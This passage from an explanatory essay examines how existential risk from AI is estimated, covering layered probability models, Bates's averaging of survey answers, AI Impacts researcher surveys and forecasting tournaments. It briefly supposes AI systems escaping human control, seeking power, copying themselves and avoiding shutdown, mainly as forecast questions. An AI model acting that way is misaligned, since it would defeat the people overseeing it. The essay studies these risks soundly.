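### When one layer depends on another

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) accepts the formula but argues that even someone with no opinion about any of the layers shouldn't assign each one 50%. The best way to oversee powerful AI will probably involve other AI, so if we fail to align AI, we lose that kind of oversight as well.

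He divides oversight into methods that require aligned AI and methods that don't, and splits the 50% chance that oversight works equally between them. Once alignment has failed, only the second kind can help, so the chance that oversight works falls to 25%. The probability of doom rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. If he adds a third kind of oversight that depends on a successful ban, the chance that oversight works falls to one in six and the probability of doom rises to 10.4%.

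These numbers come from the principle of indifference, so they depend on how Grossi divides the possibilities. If he had listed three kinds of oversight that don't need aligned AI and one that does, oversight would have kept a 37.5% chance after alignment failed, and the probability of doom would have been 7.8%. His warning about dependence doesn't rely on the exact figures. The 50% for oversight was supposed to be its chance in a world where alignment had already failed, and it is easy to write down 50% without imagining that world, a mistake Carlsmith also worried about.

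Grossi also points out that trying to create one layer can damage another. He argues that research money dried up after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chornobyl and Fukushima, and that we still use older reactors that are less safe than those we might have developed. Similarly, an attempt to ban AI research might slow down safety research and then fail, leaving people with outdated methods of oversight when powerful AI arrived anyway. A chain of conditional probabilities can include this effect, but only if the forecaster thinks to separate the two cases that "no ban" covers, one where nobody tried to ban the research and one where the attempt backfired.

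Grossi's most sceptical argument concerns ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If we add one layer for all of them and give it a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If that layer turns out to contain four separate ways to survive, and we give each a 50% chance, the probability falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that we probably can't put a number, or even a range, on the probability of doom without assuming something about these unknown ways to survive. That conclusion is too strong, because the result varies so widely only if we give each of them an even chance, and we don't have to. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that something unforeseen will save us would lower 6.25% to 5.6%.

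### "Dissolving" AI risk

So far each step has had a single number. Alex Bates, a health economist, thought forecasters had neglected their uncertainty about those numbers. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an entry in an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a foundation, he argued that if someone builds AGI, the risk of catastrophe from it getting out of control is about 1.6%. The foundation's own central figure was 15%.

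Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Their average estimates for the steps multiplied to 18.7%, while their direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. In both cases the product was modestly lower than the direct estimate, as someone worried about the multiple-stage fallacy would expect.

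Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer for the first step at random, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. Just over half the products were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

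The totals bunch at the low end because a high number can't make up for a low one in a product of probabilities. Six steps at 60% give 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10% and another rises to 100%, the total falls to 1.3%.

If the steps vary independently, uncertainty about their probabilities affects the typical overall probability but not the average. Suppose there are two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, but the average of all four is 25%, the same as multiplying the two steps' averages of 50%.

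Bates got a much lower figure because he didn't use the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. He used the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it for two probabilities, we convert them to odds, multiply the odds, take the square root and convert back. For 5,000 totals, we take the 5,000th root instead. The arithmetic mean of his totals was about 9.6%. (The 18.7% was higher because he had averaged the answers to each step by their odds too, which gives extra weight to people who are almost certain.)

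The simulation also mixed answers from different people, which matters if the same people tend to be pessimistic about every step. One commenter on the essay imagined Aida, who gives each of six steps a 10% probability, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's overall probability is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the average is 47%. If a simulation instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because it is very unlikely to pick Bjorn's answer all six times. In reply to a similar comment, Bates recalculated the survey with each person's answers kept together.

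| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Bates wasn't sure the effect of mixing was small enough to ignore, but his instinct was that it didn't invalidate the method, given how uncertain the estimates already were. The choice of average matters far more, since it changes the result by a factor of six or seven in both rows.

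### One person's uncertainty

Suppose a woman thinks we live in one of two worlds, which she considers equally likely. In the safe one, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, and in the dangerous one it is 20% (invented figures). The arithmetic mean is:

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1005, or about 10%

The two odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 4. Their product is 1 / 3,996, and the square root of that, the geometric mean, is about 1 / 63.2. This corresponds to a probability of about 1.6%, which happens to match Bates's headline figure.

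Suppose a forecaster thinks we are equally likely to live in a safe world, where the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, or a dangerous one, where it is 20%. Her overall credence in catastrophe has to be about 10%, because the law of total probability weights the risk in each world by the probability that it is ours. Among 2,000 planets in our position, half of each kind, she should expect catastrophes on one of the safe planets and 200 of the dangerous ones, or about 10% of the total. The geometric mean of the odds would lead her to expect only 31.

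Her 10% reflects her uncertainty about which world she is in, even though the risk isn't 10% in either one. The split is still worth reporting. A safety measure that breaks even at a probability of 5% is worth its cost on her current beliefs, but she should drop it if she learns that she lives in the safe world. Bates drew a similar lesson, and his advice to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world doesn't depend on his 1.6% figure.

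The geometric mean can also depend heavily on the difference between two tiny risks. titotal's Harriet divided her credence between three views of AI and got her 5.7% from a weighted arithmetic mean. If we put the risk at 99% on her gloomiest view, with one in a trillion on the hype view, the weighted geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20,000. If the risk on the hype view were one in a thousand, the geometric mean would rise to 0.9%, while the arithmetic mean would still be 5.7%.

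### Several people's opinions

The geometric mean is better justified when the numbers are different people's opinions about the same world. Suppose Ben puts the risk at 0.1% and Clara puts it at 20%. They then see evidence that both consider ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, Ben's estimate rises to 1% and Clara's to 71%.

After the two people update on evidence that multiplies their odds by ten, the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 36%. Averaging their original probabilities first gives 10%, and updating that average on the same evidence gives 53%. With the arithmetic mean, the result therefore depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the update. The geometric mean of odds gives 13.7% in either order, because multiplying both people's odds by ten also multiplies their geometric mean by ten. For a question with two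 possible answers, this is the same as the logarithmic pooling that Lohn recommends.

The woman with two possible worlds doesn't have this difficulty. The evidence is more probable in the dangerous world, so her credence in that world rises from 50% to about 74%, and her total rises to 53% whichever way she calculates it. Always giving Ben and Clara equal weight leaves out that shift in credence.

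Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining forecasts. It beat the arithmetic mean and the median in the two large comparisons of past forecasts that he knew of. For models that make mutually exclusive assumptions, he recommends the arithmetic mean. The right method for Ben and Clara depends on why we think they disagree. If we think each has noticed part of the relevant evidence, it is reasonable to take the geometric mean of their odds. If we think one of them understands AI and the other is simply wrong, but we can't tell which, they are like the two worlds, and we should take the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, which is about 10%.

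Pooling by odds also gives a lot of influence to anyone who claims to be nearly certain. If Ben said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the pooled figure would fall from 1.6% to about one in 63,000. That drop is appropriate if Ben has excellent evidence, but not if he chose the number carelessly. Bates couldn't use answers of 0% or 100%, whose odds are zero or infinite, so he changed them to 1% and 99%.

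Bates's 1.6% is therefore defensible as a summary of what 42 people thought, if we accept mixing their answers. But he mostly interpreted the simulated totals as worlds we might live in, and on that interpretation the law of total probability gives 9.6%. He told critics that both averages could plausibly be defended and that he cared more about the spread of results than about any single figure.

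Giving even a little credence to a much higher probability can raise a person's overall estimate well above her central one. Suppose someone gives 80% of her credence to Carlsmith's original 5%, and 10% each to the 1% and 40% at the ends of his range (the weights are invented). Her overall estimate is 4% + 0.1% + 4%, or 8.1%, and about half of that comes from the 40% figure, which she thinks is probably wrong.

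## What surveys of AI researchers show, and their limits

Most of the estimates so far came from people with a special interest in AI risk. Carlsmith was writing a report on it, and Bates found his 42 respondents in online communities that discuss it. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed a much wider range of people. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it wrote to every researcher it could reach who had recently published at certain leading AI conferences.

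### The 2023 and 2024 surveys

Until recently, people mostly quoted the October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reported answers from 2,778 researchers. One question, which set no date, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This is close to what we have called existential catastrophe. The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

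AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published it in September 2026, so even the newest answers were already 21 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied. AI Impacts then removed respondents it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
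|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean risk | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The commentator Richard Hanania reads quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a chart of the 2024 results, which means about a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Portfolio's figures are consistent with this: 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

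Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, sees little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, she says the surveys matter because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The surveys are strong evidence against that claim because it is about researchers' opinions, but it is harder to use them to estimate the risk itself.

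### Why the median doubled

Suppose nine researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 16.4%, and the two highest answers account for 12.2 percentage points of that. If the most worried researcher had said 20% instead of 80%, the mean would have been 9.8% and the median would still have been 5%.

If the researcher in the middle changes her answer from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises only to 17%.

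Between 2023 and 2024, the median estimate doubled but the mean rose by only about an eighth. People usually round guesses like these to 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few of them change their minds. In 2024, 1,489 researchers answered some version of the question. If two dozen of those who gave 10% had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. Opinion as a whole probably moved much less than the doubling of the median suggests.

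Rounding affects the mean differently. Some answers of 0% or 1% probably stand for tiny fractions of a per cent, but replacing them with the exact figures would hardly change the mean. Answers of 50% matter more, because some people may say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. If 8% of respondents did so, their answers would contribute 4 percentage points to the mean.

The median is the middle researcher's estimate, so it doesn't reflect how alarmed the most worried half are. The mean does, but it is also affected by careless answers. As with Ben and Clara, the better summary depends on why the respondents disagree.

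### Who answers

Under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter objected that many researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. We can work out how much this would matter. If researchers who would give at least 10% are twice as likely to reply as the others, then the 51% in the 2024 results corresponds to a smaller share of everyone invited:

0.51 / (0.51 + 2 × 0.49) = 34%

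The median of the whole group would then be below 10%, but a third of researchers would still put the risk at 10% or more. That share would fall to 5% only if the worried researchers were about 20 times as likely to reply as the others.

Grace doubts that the bias is large. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the survey asked about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Such people are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn about AI.

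This is a good answer to the suspicion that activists produced the result, but a weaker one to the commenter, because researchers who find all speculation about the future silly could have ignored even a vague invitation. Known differences between groups don't all bias the results in the same direction. Women were only about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but those who replied gave higher estimates of the risk. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

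Selection can have a large effect on survey results. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the talk. Even before Soares spoke, their median answer to an adapted version of AI Impacts' question was in the 40–60% band, and their mean was about 50%.

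The choice to attend explains only part of the difference from the researchers' 5%. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the answers estimate the risk under that condition. They also offered seven bands, with 40–60% in the middle, which someone with no opinion might choose.

They also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same words as other polls, which allows a fairer comparison. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since those polls, but people who attend a talk with that title are not very typical even of Harvard.

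Selection is just as strong in interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews. One was with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade says that it found people through its own contacts and that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say. Such interviews can help explain why some insiders are worried, but we can't use them to estimate how many are.

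### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions of its question, chosen at random. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for both the version without further conditions and the version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for the version about humans being unable to control advanced AI.

The narrower question should have received the lower answer, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but large groups chosen at random should give roughly consistent results. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A change of wording could therefore move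 the median from 5% to 10% without anyone changing their mind.

Wording affects forecasts of dates even more. In 2024 researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but a 50% chance of being able to automate all occupations by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 56 years later. In the 2023 survey the gap was more than 69 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

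The largest effect of wording appears in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses in the FAQ. They showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

Grace replies that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001%, and felt they had to enter a whole number, would have chosen 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also knows of only one study that found the effect. Her reply makes it likely that respondents who write 5% mean something like 5%, at least when asked in that way. It doesn't show which way of asking produces the better estimate, since examples about lightning could push people towards tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale could push them towards large ones.

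Researchers can also seem much less worried if a survey doesn't mention extinction. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "our survey suggests not", based on a University College London poll of more than 4,000 researchers. Portfolio reports that only 3% of them named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

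The two surveys can both be right, because a person can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now. In AI Impacts' own 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals. But we might expect anyone who really believed there was a 10% chance of human extinction to mention it. For some respondents, the 10% may be a number they produced because they were asked for one, like the cosmologist's credences about the simulation.

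The answers also leave it unclear which catastrophe the researchers had in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites January 2024 headlines announcing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The researchers had given that probability to either extinction or severe disempowerment. Grace suspects that extinction accounts for only a small part of the 5%, since some researchers commented on other disasters.

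### What expertise in AI is good for

AI researchers know more than most people about how training works and how systems fail. This knowledge helps them judge some of Carlsmith's premises, such as whether it is much harder to build AI that doesn't seek power. It helps them much less in judging whether governments would react to a trillion dollars of damage, or whether people in remote places would survive an attack. Historians, officials and epidemiologists probably know more about those questions.

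Suppose researchers could narrow the chance of AI escaping control to between 20% and 30%, but the chance of society then failing to stop it could be anywhere from 5% to 80% (invented figures). The risk of catastrophe would be between 1% and 24%. Even if researchers settled the technical question completely and put the chance of escape at exactly 25%, the range would narrow only slightly, to between 1.25% and 20%.

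Most AI researchers haven't specialised in the technical part of this question either. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher risks than the rest, which counts against the idea that the worry disappears on reflection, although worried people also have more reason to reflect. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could bias the answers downward, because someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may decide not to build it.

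AI researchers' record of predicting dates is not very reassuring. In 2016, they expected machines to have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2061. Eight years later, they had moved that date 19 years earlier. They may have been right to change it, but their earlier forecast was a poor guide to what they would soon believe.

### A lower bar for catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) drew on a wider range of expertise in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries, including policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers, over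 three rounds in late 2025.

The experts judged 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. With practical safety measures, five remained above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

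These figures sound far more alarming than AI Impacts' 10% for all future time, but the study counts much smaller disasters. It classed an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to things like democracy. Forecasting studies usually set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 times as many people. The study's financial threshold is even easier to reach, since an AI accident as expensive as Hurricane Katrina would count. Someone could, without contradiction, give such a loss a 20% chance by 2030 and extinction a one-in-a-million chance.

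We also cannot add the figures for the 18 risks, because the risks overlap heavily. The experts gave 21.5% to AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% to reckless competition between developers or states, and a single disaster could easily involve both.

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as averages of personal beliefs, and 10% as a convenient threshold for comparing risks. They warn that slightly different definitions could move some risks above or below it. The study is more useful for deciding which dangers to work on first than for estimating how likely humanity is to survive.

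### Ten experts who read the same arguments

A Bayesian weighs an expert's answer by its likelihood ratio, like any other evidence, and some answers deserve hardly any weight. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 AI models. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers. The models' close agreement is weak evidence because they learned from much of the same text, probably including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, polls or the like. They might well have said 10% whether or not AI is dangerous, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

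Human experts also learn from one another. In an invented example, ten experts all say that superintelligent AI would escape human control. Your prior for this claim is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and each expert is twice as likely to say this if the claim is true as if it is false. How much you should raise your probability depends on how the experts came to agree.

| How the ten experts reached their view | Likelihood ratio | Your posterior |
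|---|---|---|
| Each one worked it out independently | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 98% |
| They relied on three independent lines of evidence | 2³ = 8 | 30% |
| All of them read the same arguments and accepted them | 2 | 9.5% |

In the last row, once you know that the first expert accepted the arguments, the other nine tell you nothing new. This also limits what we can learn from a very large survey. If r measures how closely the respondents' errors go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then the average of n equally reliable answers is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

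n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between researchers' errors (r) were 0.1, the 1,489 researchers in the 2024 survey would provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and surveying another 100,000 would add very little.

The dependence between people's answers is particularly clear in the Harvard audience. After the talk, 29 people raised their estimates and six lowered them, which moved the median into the 60–80% band. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of more than 3,700 in favour of a real upward shift. That ratio measures the evidence that the event changed people's opinions. It doesn't make the opinions 3,700 times more credible, because all 29 had just listened to the same speaker. The Delphi panel has a milder version of this problem, since reading other people's reasons helps experts correct misunderstandings but makes their final answers less independent.

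Experts who have all read the same argument can still provide evidence about whether it is sound by checking it. Suppose ten experts check an argument that contains a hidden flaw, and each has an independent 20% chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If none of them would object to a sound argument, all ten are about nine times as likely to accept a sound argument as a flawed one. But if the argument is outside their field and each has only a 2% chance of finding the flaw, they will all miss it about 82% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.2. AI researchers might resemble the first group when they judge a claim about gradient descent, and the second when they judge how governments would respond to a disaster.

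Readers who have studied the arguments also have to avoid counting them twice. If the woman with the 4.1% estimate had already taken Carlsmith's report into account, and then learned that it had persuaded many researchers, she should raise her estimate only to the extent that they were better able than she was to find its mistakes.

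## What forecasting tournaments, expert panels and AI forecasters show, and their limits

The AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys didn't have to defend their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out what happens when people do. Since 2022 it has paid forecasters to debate existential risk with one another, checked some of their forecasts against events, and assembled a regular panel of experts. In September 2026 it began publishing forecasts by AI models.

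### The persuasion tournament

The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers, and they could win prizes for good reasons. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians:

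| By | AI catastrophe, superforecasters | AI catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction from AI, superforecasters | Extinction from AI, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The superforecasters put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1% and of extinction at 0.38%, the figures The Irish Times quoted.

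The experts rated an AI catastrophe by 2100 nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did. For a catastrophe by 2030, the ratio was 35, so the groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future.

Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and they weren't a random sample of their field. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

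The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe. But when the Institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the risks, both gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests they thought work on AI risk was underfunded compared with work on the other risks.

Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been good Bayesians, carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They think participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant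 future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Some participants blamed the format for how little the tournament changed people's minds. One recalled that his teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback arrived after he had forgotten the question. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complicated disagreements in comment threads. They may be right about the tournament, but the Institute's next project, which used smaller groups and video calls, also changed people's minds very little.

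### Paying people to forecast the end of the world

A forecasting tournament normally uses a scoring rule that makes honesty the best policy. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who reports a probability p pays a penalty of p² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)² if it does. If her real credence is q, she should expect a penalty of:

(1 − q) × p² + q × (1 − p)²

This is smallest when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. But if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to impose the second penalty. Only the first term then matters to her, and she can reduce it to zero by reporting a probability of zero, whatever she believes. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could still score her forecast, but a forecaster in 2022 would have had to wait up to 78 years to be paid.

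For dates after 2030, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and those who predicted the others best received the highest scores. The best fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

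If people who understand others' opinions are also better at predicting the distant future, we should prefer these lower figures. Hadshar considers that link plausible but not established. She also points out that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting one another's forecasts. They are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may just know what their friends think. If everyone in a group makes the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards whoever predicts that mistake.

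The answer format also affects estimates, especially of very small probabilities. In an experiment that was part of the tournament project, members of the public gave estimates almost a millionfold lower when they saw an example about lightning and answered in the form "1 in X". An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who already had opinions, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could be enormous. If the format lowered the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% only a thousandfold, it would become about 1 in 260,000.

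The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, so they weren't limited to round percentages, but that doesn't show the figure was right. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thinks the tournament's figures could be too high or too low, and values them mainly as a starting point for discussion.

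### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. The Institute found them through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks both groups read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

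The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% at the start of the project and 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Lohn used 0.1% and 25% in his example about ignorance because those were the groups' opinions before the discussion. The final figures would have suited his argument just as well, since many participants said that the arguments they heard during the project weren't why they changed their numbers.

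The final estimates are almost the same as Ben's and Clara's. Here too, the right way to average them depends on why the two sides disagree, which the project was meant to find out.

The Institute looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the Institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points).

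We can see why by working through the sceptics' side. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding a probability of about 1%, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. By the law of total probability, their present estimate has to equal the average of their possible later ones. If x is their estimate after METR finds no such abilities:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%

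This makes x about 0.09%. The sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold if the finding came, but they were 99% sure it wouldn't, and without it their estimate would barely change. People who are confident about the answer to a question will almost always expect that answer to change their estimate very little. The Institute suspects that no single question would do much to settle a disagreement this large, because people who knew of such a question would already disagree less.

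The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies and from AI caught seeking power. Neither group would learn much from evidence about AI's economic effects, although people often argue about them. For a follow-up, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 more questions that might be informative.

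### A disagreement about when

The sceptics and the concerned group both thought "powerful AI" was likely by 2100, giving it probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively. The term meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% probability to AI causing human extinction, a collapse in population or a severe fall in well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%.

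The sceptics expected everything to take much longer. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The thousand-year question also covers milder disasters, so we can't attribute the whole increase from 0.12% to 30% to the longer period. Still, the 0.12% isn't proof that sceptics think AI is safe, since many of them found their own estimates worryingly high.

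According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups also started with different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants remembered that humans' arrival drove many large mammals to extinction, and they had more faith in multi-step theoretical arguments. In a comment on the Institute's summary, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to use theory, because the historical record supports the opposite prediction. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that an argument that can't persuade clever people with a record of good predictions probably isn't good enough.

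The superforecasters remained unpersuaded, which would be strong evidence for a low estimate if their forecasting record were relevant to AI. The 2022 tournament has since provided a partial test of whether it is.

### Who was right about the first three years

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate on those questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

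Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The questions covered three language-model benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. They also covered a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
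|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on the QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts seem to have expected more progress in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

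A Bayesian can use the AI results to compare the groups. On the first question, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts is 21.4 / 9.3, or 2.3. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, but only if the results were independent. They all depended on how fast language models improved, so the true ratio could be as low as 3, about what a typical question gives by itself. Either ratio favours the experts on the speed of AI progress, but provides very little evidence about whether powerful AI would kill people.

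The Institute also found no link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the others. Readers therefore can't use these data to decide whose estimates of extinction risk to adopt.

The individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. The Institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who applied the same rule to AI catastrophe would be right every year until one happened. So a good score on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can recognise the exceptional year. Superforecasters mostly earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within about two years, so relying on it for forecasts to 2100 is a large extrapolation.

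Forecasters also underestimated AI outside the tournament. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, experts and superforecasters predicted that language models wouldn't gain certain dangerous abilities in biology until at least 2030, although other research indicated that some models already had them. The Institute's expert panel likewise underestimated the length of the tasks that AI could complete.

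### The expert panel in 2026
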